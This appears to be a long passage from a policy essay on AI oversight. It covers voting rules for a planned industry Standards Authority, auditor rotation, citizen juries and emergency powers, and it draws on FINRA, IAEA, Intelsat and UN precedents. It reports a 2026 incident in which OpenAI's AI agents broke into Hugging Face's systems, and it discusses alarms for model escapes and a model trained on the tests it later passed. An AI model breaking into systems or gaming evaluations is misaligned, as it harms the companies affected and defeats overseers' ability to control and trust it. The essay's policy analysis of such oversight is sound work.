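Investors could fairly object that they bought shares in a company where no panel could veto a product's release. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due within a year. It would still owe this money while a panel held back the product meant to pay for it. Agreements with earlier investors, many of them unpublished, may also give some of them a right to refuse such a veto.

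Yet investors have made large concessions to own part of a frontier developer. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control before the listing. Anthropic then warned buyers in the prospectus that it might make decisions that hurt its profits, and the shares rose more than 34% on their first day. The company also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to pay almost two years of commitments at the current rate, so a delay of a few months would not have ruined it. A developer would find it easiest to add a panel when investors are competing to buy in, with the terms in the prospectus and a time limit on each review.

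Anthropic's public shareholders could neither stop the founders from supporting such an amendment nor force them to accept it. Legislators could remove the need for consent by requiring a panel at every frontier developer, just as Germany requires companies to seat employee directors. The law would have to apply based on where a company sells its models, because companies can change the state where they are incorporated. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package.

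## Voting and rotation in shared oversight bodies

A release panel in one company's charter binds only that company, so its rivals can launch their own models while the panel deliberates. A shared oversight body could apply the same rules to all the companies. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on one with Google and Anthropic, and press reports gave its provisional name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December nobody appeared to have announced its launch.

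### The planned Standards Authority

The idea for the standards body came from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first wanted the government to oversee the body. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. White House officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported that the companies would go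 ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group disagrees about whether the authority should also run tests itself. CAISI, the government body that evaluates models, already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. Even without such powers, the authority would have influence through certification, because an auditor that failed a founding developer's model might worry about keeping its certificate.

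The authority would also decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would probably be exempt at first but could come under the standards later. The founders would thus write the test for when their competitors must follow their rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. When 李 reported on the plan, the group had not decided who could join.

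The candidates for chief executive, chair and other senior posts included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, investor David Friedberg, and a former White House adviser from each of the Trump and Biden administrations. The group had not yet contacted some of them. Its candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano knows the subject very well, but the foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so he would advise the overseer of a company he helps govern.

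### What companies have promised in the meantime

On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models, empower a team to check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee read the reports. The accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Each company can therefore pick its own examiner and negotiate what the examiner will look at.

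The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether a company meets these deadlines, but no law punishes it for missing them.

The accord also says the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. Austin thinks this works like a soft exemption from competition law, which the companies had called the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. But the administration could still threaten to prosecute them if they used the meetings to agree on a slowdown. A shared body that can delay its members' products would need firmer legal protection.

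Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators among their staff. These evaluators could watch a training run go wrong, whereas an auditor might read about it months later. But the companies would still decide what to do about a warning.

The Paris call of 9 November extends to more countries. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text, in which developers promise to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra covered neither stage. Developers make a looser promise on outside evaluation, which they will support only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with sharing news of incidents.

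Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the call sets no common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA says it is too weak. A company can therefore build the off switch and decide for itself when to use it. Stanciuc counts six states and ten companies among the signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. BetaKit reports that the call remains open to new endorsements, which may explain the additional states. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

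None of these arrangements has members who vote, so each company settles any disagreement about its own models. A standing authority would have to allocate seats and votes, as several older organisations have done.

### FINRA's public majority

The three companies followed the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body, but firms that sell securities to the public must generally belong to it. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them.

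FINRA's by-laws require more public governors than industry governors. A full board has typically had eleven public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, medium-sized firms elect one and large firms elect three, so large firms cannot take all the seats. Governors serve three-year terms and can serve only two in a row.

The public majority resulted from a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices, which was their profit, at a quarter of a dollar or more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator, investigated and concluded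 in 1996 that the association had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The association agreed to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry.

The SEC noticed that a self-regulator was serving its members and made it change. The SEC still approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC could review the case. Austin argues that FINRA works only because of this supervision, and that the Standards Authority has nothing equivalent. If the founders of the AI body copied FINRA's board without similar supervision, they would be copying the part of FINRA that the SEC had to correct.

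Even when public members hold a majority, their independence depends on who selects them. FINRA's board appoints its public governors from a list drawn up by its nominating committee. An AI authority could instead let a legislature or a body chosen by lottery fill its public seats.

### Permanent and rotating seats at the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which One Project takes as its model for governing AI, has a board of 35 states. Each year the outgoing board fills 13 of the seats with the states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, either in the world or in their region. The other member states elect 22 more for two-year terms, with a quota for each region, and a state cannot win one of the regional seats twice in a row. The leading nuclear powers therefore stay on the board almost continuously while most other states take turns.

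An AI authority with the same rule would reserve seats for the developers with the most capable models, so a company that overtook Anthropic would gain a seat even if it had not been a founding member. But a company's capability is a reason to watch it closely and doesn't show that it will supervise others well. The sitting board would also judge which developers were most capable, and its members could be slow to notice a newcomer.

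No state has a veto on the IAEA's board, and most decisions need only a majority of the states that vote yes or no. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The resolution would have failed if it had needed two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes. Many governments would rather abstain than offend a powerful state, and members of an AI authority might do the same with a company whose models they depend on. If the authority counted only yes and no votes, these abstentions would not protect the company.

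The IAEA's history also shows how hard it is to change the allocation of seats later. Member states agreed in 1999 to enlarge the board to 43 seats, but a quarter-century later too few had ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

### Votes in proportion to money at Intelsat

If the founding companies pay for the Standards Authority, they may expect votes in return. A group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites, and its members' votes depended on how much they invested. The American member, the company Comsat, began with 61% of the votes. Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan had the rest.

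A simple majority would have let Comsat decide everything alone, so important decisions needed a share of the vote at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's, which meant 73.5% at the start. Comsat could block any proposal but needed other members' votes to pass one, and the Europeans could also block proposals if they voted together.

A permanent agreement replaced these rules in 1973. Each member's share of the votes now depended on its use of the satellites, and no governor could cast more than 40%. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. A governor with 40% could stop a proposal from reaching two-thirds but needed at least three allies to block it altogether.

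In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build advanced AI. Its rules show that a dominant member may accept limits on its power if it keeps the largest share. But countries joined Intelsat to get telephone and television links, and developers have less reason to join an oversight body because membership mostly brings inspections. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and organised its own satellite network, and China could similarly develop its own AI standards.

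### How Luxembourg had a vote but no power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In 1958 the six countries of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, shared 17 votes in its Council of ministers. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of those votes to pass by qualified majority.

| Country | Votes | Share of votes | Chance that its vote decides |
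|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 31.25% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 18.75% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0% |

Luxembourg could decide the result only if the other members' votes in favour totalled exactly 11. Each of them had either four votes or two, so that total was always even and could never be 11.

The last column uses a measure that the British scientist Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and the American lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered in the 1960s. It is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' yes and no votes in which a member's own vote changes the result. For Belgium, the five other countries could vote in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Belgium's two votes changed the result when the others had cast 10 or 11 yes votes, which happened when the Netherlands and exactly two of the large countries voted yes. There are three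 ways to choose the two large countries and two ways for Luxembourg to vote, so Belgium was decisive in 6 of the 32 combinations, or 18.75%.

Luxembourg could veto decisions that required unanimity. Its vote could also matter when the Council acted without a Commission proposal, because the 12 votes then had to come from at least four countries. In 1973 the Community grew to nine members, and Luxembourg received 2 votes out of 58. Its share was smaller than before, but its votes could now be needed to reach the required total, for example when the four largest countries had cast 40 of the 41 votes needed.

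Banzhaf found a worse case in Nassau County, New York, where the six members of the county board had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. Any two of the three members with the most votes formed a majority, so the member with 21 votes, 18% of the total, could never change the outcome.

### Vetoes and rotation at the United Nations

The UN Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones, who serve two-year terms and cannot serve consecutive terms. A non-procedural decision needs nine votes in favor and no vote against from a permanent member. If we count abstentions as votes against for simplicity, an elected member is decisive in 84 of the 16,384 combinations of the other members' votes, and a permanent member in 848, about ten times as many. More than 97% of all possible combinations of votes result in inaction.

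A permanent veto also protects its holder. In February 2022, 11 of the 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for a resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. If the founders of an AI authority had vetoes, a founder that broke the rules could block any action against it, so the authority would need to bar members from voting on their own cases.

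Rotation has not kept money away from the elected members of the UN Security Council. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% on average while it sat on the council, and by more in years when the council had important business. Aid fell back soon after the country left. The study does not prove that the money changed votes, but the timing makes it hard to believe that the United States had other reasons for giving it. A developer could similarly offer cheap computing or research grants to whoever held a public seat that year. The authority could forbid new deals of this kind during a member's term and for some time afterwards.

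### An invented AI authority

An authority might have three founding companies and three public members. The founders pay most of the costs and have four votes each, while the public members have one each. On paper, the public members have 3 of the 15 votes, or 20%.

| Votes needed to pass a proposal | Chance that one company's vote decides | Chance that one public member's vote decides | If the companies vote together |
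|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (8 of 15) | 50% | 0% | They win every vote |
| Two-thirds (10 of 15) | 37.5% | 18.75% | They win every vote |
| Majority, including at least two public members | 25% | 25% | They need two public members to pass anything |

Under majority rule, any two companies have the eight votes they need, while one company and all three public members together have only seven. Like Luxembourg, the public members could therefore never change the outcome of a vote. They could speak and read confidential reports, but without voting power they would be poor candidates for the believable witness that Landemore and Tang want.

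Under a two-thirds rule, a public member with a quarter as many votes as a company has half as much power. Admitting a fourth company with four votes has a similar effect. A majority is then 10 of 19 votes, so two companies need two public members to reach it. Each public member's chance of deciding the outcome rises from zero to 18.75%, even though the public's share of the votes falls. Whether Meta can join the Standards Authority is unsettled, and the answer could affect the power of every other member.

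These percentages assume that members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. Companies with a common interest in light rules would often vote together, and then neither a two-thirds rule nor a fourth company would help the public members. Requiring the consent of two public members would restrain the companies even when they vote together.

However, like any veto, that requirement protects the public only if developers need permission to release a model. If they can release it unless the authority orders a halt, two companies can block the order by voting no. To protect the public in both situations, the founders could agree to let any two public members impose a temporary hold, say for 30 days. Extending the hold would require a vote of all the authority's members except the company concerned.

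### Auditors who have to move on

Votes matter little if the inspectors who inform the voters have grown too close to the companies. Accountants have long dealt with this problem. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron for 16 years, kept staff permanently in its offices and earned $52 million from it in 2000, more than half of that for non-audit work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Andersen's staff had the kind of access that embedded evaluators will have at AI developers, but they were not independent of Enron.

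American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over to another partner after five years. The European Union goes further by requiring companies to change their audit firm, normally after ten years, though member states can allow longer.

Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) studied audit partner rotation in China using records of the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in a new partner's first. This suggests that new partners notice things their predecessors missed, and that partners are stricter when they know a successor will soon read their files. But Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021), using confidential data from the American audit regulator, found no decline in quality during a partner's term and little benefit from a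 fresh look. Rotation may help more where auditors are less closely supervised, as AI evaluators are now.

Replacing a whole audit firm loses more knowledge than replacing individual auditors. Italy has required companies to change firms since the 1970s, and Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited accounts was lower in a new firm's first three years than later. In the United States, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, with no extra risk after a long relationship. American companies chose when to change auditors, so some may have done so because they had something to hide, but Italian companies had no such choice. For AI evaluators, it seems better to rotate individuals and keep the organisation, so that newcomers can learn from colleagues who already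 know the developer's systems.

### Inspectors who live next to the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and reassigns them after at most seven years to keep them objective. These inspectors resemble embedded evaluators more closely than auditors do, because they are on site every working day and can see equipment as well as paperwork. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the time limit, which is hard to do because the limit applies to every plant.

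Stationing inspectors on site is not enough. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had kept inspectors at the plant for years. Its review found that both it and the operator had failed to follow up on earlier warnings, including some from other plants. Evaluators spread across several AI developers would need a way to pool what they learn, and confidentiality agreements with each company could prevent this.

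Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) provide better evidence on familiarity in a study of nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had visited the factory before or when the factory paid for the audit. More experienced and better trained auditors reported more violations. Rotation therefore works best if inspectors move between sites but stay in the profession. This is harder in AI because few people are qualified and the developers want to hire them.

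Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different way of choosing and paying pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it cannot show how much the lottery alone contributed.

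Under the White House accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment. The Standards Authority could instead charge every developer a levy, draw each developer's evaluator from a certified list, and send a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. The budget would not be large by the industry's standards, but the founders would have to give up choosing who examines them.

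## Limits of scale: time, secrecy, expertise and reach

A panel with fair voting rules and independent inspectors can still fail if it meets too late, cannot see the evidence, or depends on the company to explain it. Even an assembly of several hundred people is tiny compared with the public that AI affects.

### Months against weeks

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė's OECD study covered deliberative bodies chosen by lot between 1986 and 2019. Among cases with known preparation times, 48% took at least 12 weeks to prepare and 98% took at least five. Members then met for an average of 3.7 full days over 6.6 weeks. With 12 weeks of preparation and an average meeting period, the whole process takes more than four months. DemNext's *Before the assembly* suggests a similar timetable, with at least two months for design and political commitment, up to two more for the lottery, and then at least four full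 days of meetings.

AI models come out much faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 tests into one index of capability. Seventeen models led the index in turn between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. An assembly that took four months to judge a leading model would typically finish after two other models had taken the lead.

Epoch counts any rise in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so the true turnover is somewhat slower. The index covers the whole industry, but a single company can release leading models nearly as fast. Based on the dates in Epoch's table, Anthropic released five leading models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, in about 28 weeks, with gaps of 73, 70, 42 and 12 days.

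Companies choose these dates, and a law or charter could make them wait. But if every release needed a new assembly, and assemblies ran one at a time, Anthropic could have got a decision on only one of those five models in the same period. It makes more sense for an assembly to set the standard once a year and for a standing pool of trained jurors to apply it. A standing pool also saves the time needed to recruit members, which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found was usually three to eight weeks. If the evidence is ready, a jury could give its verdict within a week or two.

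### Decisions that cannot wait a week

The break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, unfolded within two weeks in July 2026. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its height to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

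Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. At that point the company didn't know who the attacker was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

No citizen panel at OpenAI could have stopped the attack, because nobody there knew there was anything to decide. The company then had about a day between finding the evidence and making its announcement. A small panel already on call might have been able to act in that time, but an assembly could not have. The review that followed took five weeks, which is long enough for a jury to hear evidence.

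Rules agreed in advance can govern the fastest decisions, but a duty to halt a test when an alarm sounds works only if the alarm sounds in time. At OpenAI, the alert came six days after the height of the attack, so this rule would have halted the test far too late. A better rule would also forbid risky tests until an outside inspector had staged a harmless breakout and confirmed that the alarm worked.

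Strict rules interrupt work, and citizens should weigh that loss too. Suppose only one alarm in 50 is real and each stop lasts six hours. Then 300 hours of work, or twelve and a half days, are lost for each real escape caught. That loss is small compared with the harm from an escape that could reach a hospital, but large compared with the harm from one that could only waste some electricity.

A standing pool could handle decisions that allow a day or two. Suppose 15 jurors from a pool of 60 must meet within 24 hours. If each has a 40% chance of being free, at least 15 will be available more than 99% of the time. Over a holiday, that chance might fall to 25%, and the panel could meet only 55% of the time. The people who can come at once are also not typical of the pool. If 20 of the 60 are retired and 70% of them are free, compared with 25% of the others, retired people will make up 58% of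 those available. A rota would avoid this problem. Five jurors could be on call each week, as hospital doctors are, and each would serve about one week in twelve.

### Emergency powers that expire

Someone still has to act in the first hour of an emergency, and that will usually be a manager. Democracies often give officials emergency powers that lapse unless a legislature approves them, but officials can dispute whether the limit applies, and legislatures can keep renewing the powers. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not approved. When air operations over Libya passed that limit in 2011, the Obama administration argued that they did not count as hostilities. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times, and it lasted almost two years.

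The Libyan failure suggests that an AI developer should define an emergency by facts an outsider can check, such as a model reaching the internet without permission. The French failure suggests making each renewal harder than the last, as South Africa's constitution does. A state of emergency there lasts at most 21 days unless parliament extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and any later one needs 60%. A developer could let a manager impose emergency measures for 72 hours, require a majority vote of the on-call jurors to extend them, and bring in a new, larger jury for each further extension.

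Some emergencies call for looser restrictions. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so the team had to use an open model on its own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without those filters, according to The Record. A manager should be able to grant such access quickly, and it could safely lapse after two weeks unless jurors approved it. But nobody can take back a model once its files are on the internet, so emergency powers should not extend to publishing one.

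### What lay members would need to see

Developers have three main kinds of secret. The first is a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies them has the model. The second is security flaws that an attacker could exploit, and the third is trade secrets, including training methods and plans for future products.

Jurors don't need all of a developer's confidential information. They have no use for the weights, because nobody can judge a model by reading billions of numbers. They need to know that a model got into a simulated hospital network in two hours, but not how it did so. They usually don't need the training recipe either, though they should know if the company trained the model on the tests it later passed.

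Larger panels are more likely to leak. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking, a jury of 15 has a 14% chance of at least one leak, and an assembly of 200 has an 87% chance. Secret evidence should therefore go to juries, while assemblies work on questions they can discuss in public. A jury also adds few people to the hundreds of employees who may already know the secret.

Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes that the public define values and that experts decide matters beyond public view, such as national security. But a model that can break into power grids is a matter of national security, so this division would exclude citizens from the decisions where a mistake could do the most harm. The division is also more cautious than the American courts, where ordinary juries have decided spying cases for decades.

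### Cleared jurors or closed hearings

One way to protect secrets is to vet the jurors. Full security clearance often takes months, but members of a standing pool could get it before they are needed. Vetting also gives whoever does it power over who serves. Suppose people with close relatives abroad make up 20% of the pool. If the vetting rejects 40% of them and 10% of everyone else, their share falls to about 14%. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a government or company could also easily use vetting to exclude its critics.

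American courts avoid the need to clear jurors by controlling what evidence they see. Under a 1980 law, a judge can replace a secret document with a summary if the summary leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make his case. For an AI jury, the panel's own inspector could read the full file and certify that the summary was fair.

The main alternative is a closed hearing without jurors, which works badly when only one side attends. For most of its history, the American court that approves secret surveillance had nobody to argue against the government. It rejected 11 of more than 33,900 government applications between 1979 and 2012. That figure makes the court look more lenient than it was. Its presiding judge told senators in 2013 that it had recently required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications.

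British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who read secret evidence and argue for the person it affects. Once they have read it, they can hardly talk to that person about the case, which makes it difficult to answer false accusations. This would matter much less in a decision about releasing an AI system, because an advocate arguing for delay on the public's behalf would have no client whose private knowledge she needed.

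The best arrangement seems to be a jury without security clearance that reads certified summaries and hears an advocate with clearance argue against the company. The public would still have to accept a verdict without seeing all the reasons for it. The jury could immediately publish its vote and the standard the model failed, then release the rest of its reasons once the company had fixed the flaw.

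### Whoever writes the briefing

A briefing can sway its readers even if everything in it is true. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave better long-term survival, but some patients died during or soon after the operation. When the figures showed how many people would live, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same figures showed how many would die. The doctors were as susceptible as everyone else, so replacing jurors with experts would not prevent this effect.

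Whoever chooses how to describe a model's refusal rate to a jury has some influence over the verdict. For example, a developer could truthfully say that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, while a critic could use the same rate to say that it would comply with 20,000 out of every million.

The French climate convention of 2019–20 shows how organisers can shape the work of a large assembly. The prime minister named the two heads of its governance committee, which divided the subject into five themes and appointed 19 technical advisers. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports that these advisers used a rough scale from low to high to rate the effect of each group of measures, and gave members the ratings only days before the final vote. Nobody had added the effects together, so members could not tell whether their plan would cut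 emissions by 40%, as the government had asked.

The members still acted independently, taking the carbon tax off the agenda and obtaining an extra session. Giraudet and colleagues, who watched the proceedings, conclude that the committees had significant influence but left the citizens free to choose. The late ratings are the more important lesson for an AI jury. A company could meet a duty to disclose its test results by delivering them the night before a vote, when nobody would have time to study them. The jury's allotted time should therefore start only when its inspector certifies that the evidence is complete.

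### Opposing experts and the power to call witnesses

Organisers normally pick the experts themselves. Members could ask for information or invite their own speakers in only 35% of the cases that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė examined. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* recommends that an arm's-length coordinating team run the process.

Opposing experts, the usual remedy for one-sided evidence in trials, do not always help. Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors expert evidence based on sound or flawed research and sometimes added an opposing expert who criticised it. The criticism made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at telling good research from bad. A company with a weak case could exploit this by hiring an expert to criticise all the evidence against it.

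Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins (2009) had volunteers solve problems with advice from two competing experts. The advice alone did not bring less knowledgeable volunteers up to the level of the others, but the gap closed when the experts faced a penalty for lying or a chance that someone would check what they said.

In an experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), judges were closer to the position of a jury that cannot see secret files, because they answered questions about a story they were not allowed to read. In some sessions, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short quotations. In others, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. Unlike these questions, release decisions may not have definite answers, but the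 result supports giving a jury two opposing experts who can both read the confidential evidence and quote from it.

Members also need to be able to request missing information. OpenAI (2026) said that its board's safety committee would oversee the review of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's own report left out the instructions it had given the agents. A citizen jury with the right to demand documents could have asked for those instructions and for the records from May and June. The jury would probably have needed an expert to notice the gaps, because people new to a subject rarely know what a complete file should contain.

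### What an assembly costs

The French convention had an original budget of €4.5 million but cost €6.7 million, or about €45,000 for each of its 150 members. Daily allowances came to about €1,460 per member, around 3% of the total, and most of the rest went on logistics and professional facilitators.

Ireland has spent less. Mc Donagh's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*, in Echo Live, reports that the country's first assembly of 99 citizens cost just over €2 million in two years, which is about €20,000 per member, and that the 2023 assembly on drug use cost €1.6 million for six meetings. Local assemblies are cheaper still. Involve's *Frequently asked questions* puts participant costs at £20,000 to £30,000 for about 50 people, or £400 to £600 each, before other expenses. In Boulder, Colorado, members receive $1,000 each, according to New America's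 *Dollars for Democracy*.

At the French rate, a global assembly of 1,000 people would cost about €45 million. That is less than 0.1% of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend within a year. Frontier developers could easily afford it, but an assembly that relied on their donations might hesitate to offend them, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

### A few hundred people and eight billion

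Language makes a global assembly harder to run than a national one. The European Union has 24 official languages, so interpreting directly from each into every other involves 552 combinations. Interpreting everything through one shared language reduces this to 46, but any mistake made in interpreting into that language is then passed on to all the others. Anthropic's AI interviewer talked to users in 70 languages, according to Landemore, and interpreting directly between that many would involve 4,830 combinations. AI can make interpretation on that scale affordable, though organisers will struggle to check its output in languages that few of them speak.

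A global assembly of 1,000 would have one member for every 8.2 million people. India would have about 178 seats, and New Zealand could expect fewer than one. The sample would still be accurate, because sampling error depends on the number of seats and hardly at all on population size. But almost nobody would have any personal connection with the assembly. Even if a new one met every year for 60 years, a person's chance of ever serving would be about 1 in 137,000.

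Giraudet and colleagues found that members of the French convention agreed among themselves but failed to win much support from the wider public, even within one country. The members tended to see outsiders as a threat to the coherence of their plan, and they voted against putting most of the eligible measures to a referendum. A global body that decided what a billion people's chatbots may do would need far more trust than the French members earned.

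### Assemblies drawn from other assemblies

Federated assemblies would let more people take part by linking local bodies to larger ones. In the plan by Halpern and colleagues, people sign up for assemblies based on a place or a shared interest. Two or more assemblies can form a parent assembly, which draws its members by lottery from the assemblies below it. Parent assemblies can combine in the same way, up to a global assembly.

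Suppose three cities have 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 people, and each has an assembly of 100. Together they form a regional assembly, also of 100. The lottery takes 50 members from the first city's assembly, 30 from the second and 20 from the third. Someone in the largest city has a 1 in 5,000 chance of joining its assembly and then a 1 in 2 chance of moving up, so the overall chance is 1 in 10,000. In the smallest city the chances are 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5, which also gives 1 in 10,000.

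The selection algorithm guarantees this equality at every level when each person belongs to one local assembly and each assembly has one parent. It also guarantees seats in proportion to population. A city whose population entitles it to 3.7 seats gets four seats 70% of the time and three otherwise.

Someone who joined five interest groups could have five chances of reaching the regional assembly. Halpern and colleagues prevent this by making people who join more groups less likely to be eligible for promotion from any one of them. Everyone's overall chance is still equal, though a group may get one seat fewer than its share rounded down. For more complex networks, they have not proved that a fair lottery always exists. Their program found one in all but 15 of 6,400 simulated cases. It did not finish on those 15, which were among the largest.

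The guarantees cover only people who have signed up, so they don't correct for self-selection. Padding the membership lists could also distort the result. If the smallest city's assembly invented 200,000 members, its share of the regional seats would rise from 20% to 33%. Halpern and colleagues suggest starting from small communities whose members know each other and joining only with others they trust. This would help, but growth would be slow.

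They also do not settle who would pay for the system or how to replace members gradually. Once the lower assemblies existed, though, a new parent assembly would not need to recruit volunteers from scratch. A network of national assemblies that already met on other subjects could therefore produce a global panel on AI within weeks.

### AI as the mediator

Software could let far more people deliberate than human facilitators can handle. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks a winner by applying a voting rule to those predictions. Members then criticise the winning statement,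 and the system revises it.

More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. This was a modest lead, and the mediators were participants without professional training. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. A further trial with 200 people who matched the British population gave similar results.

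The members never talked to each other, and the system did not check facts. It could help people agree on what a model should refuse to do, where the answer depends on their values, but it would be little help in judging whether a model is safe, because a group can agree on something false.

AI can also sort the opinions of thousands of people. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas for the area's future. Software from Jigsaw, a part of Google, helped summarise the results. No human team could have done that as quickly, but the residents chose to take part, so they were not a random sample.

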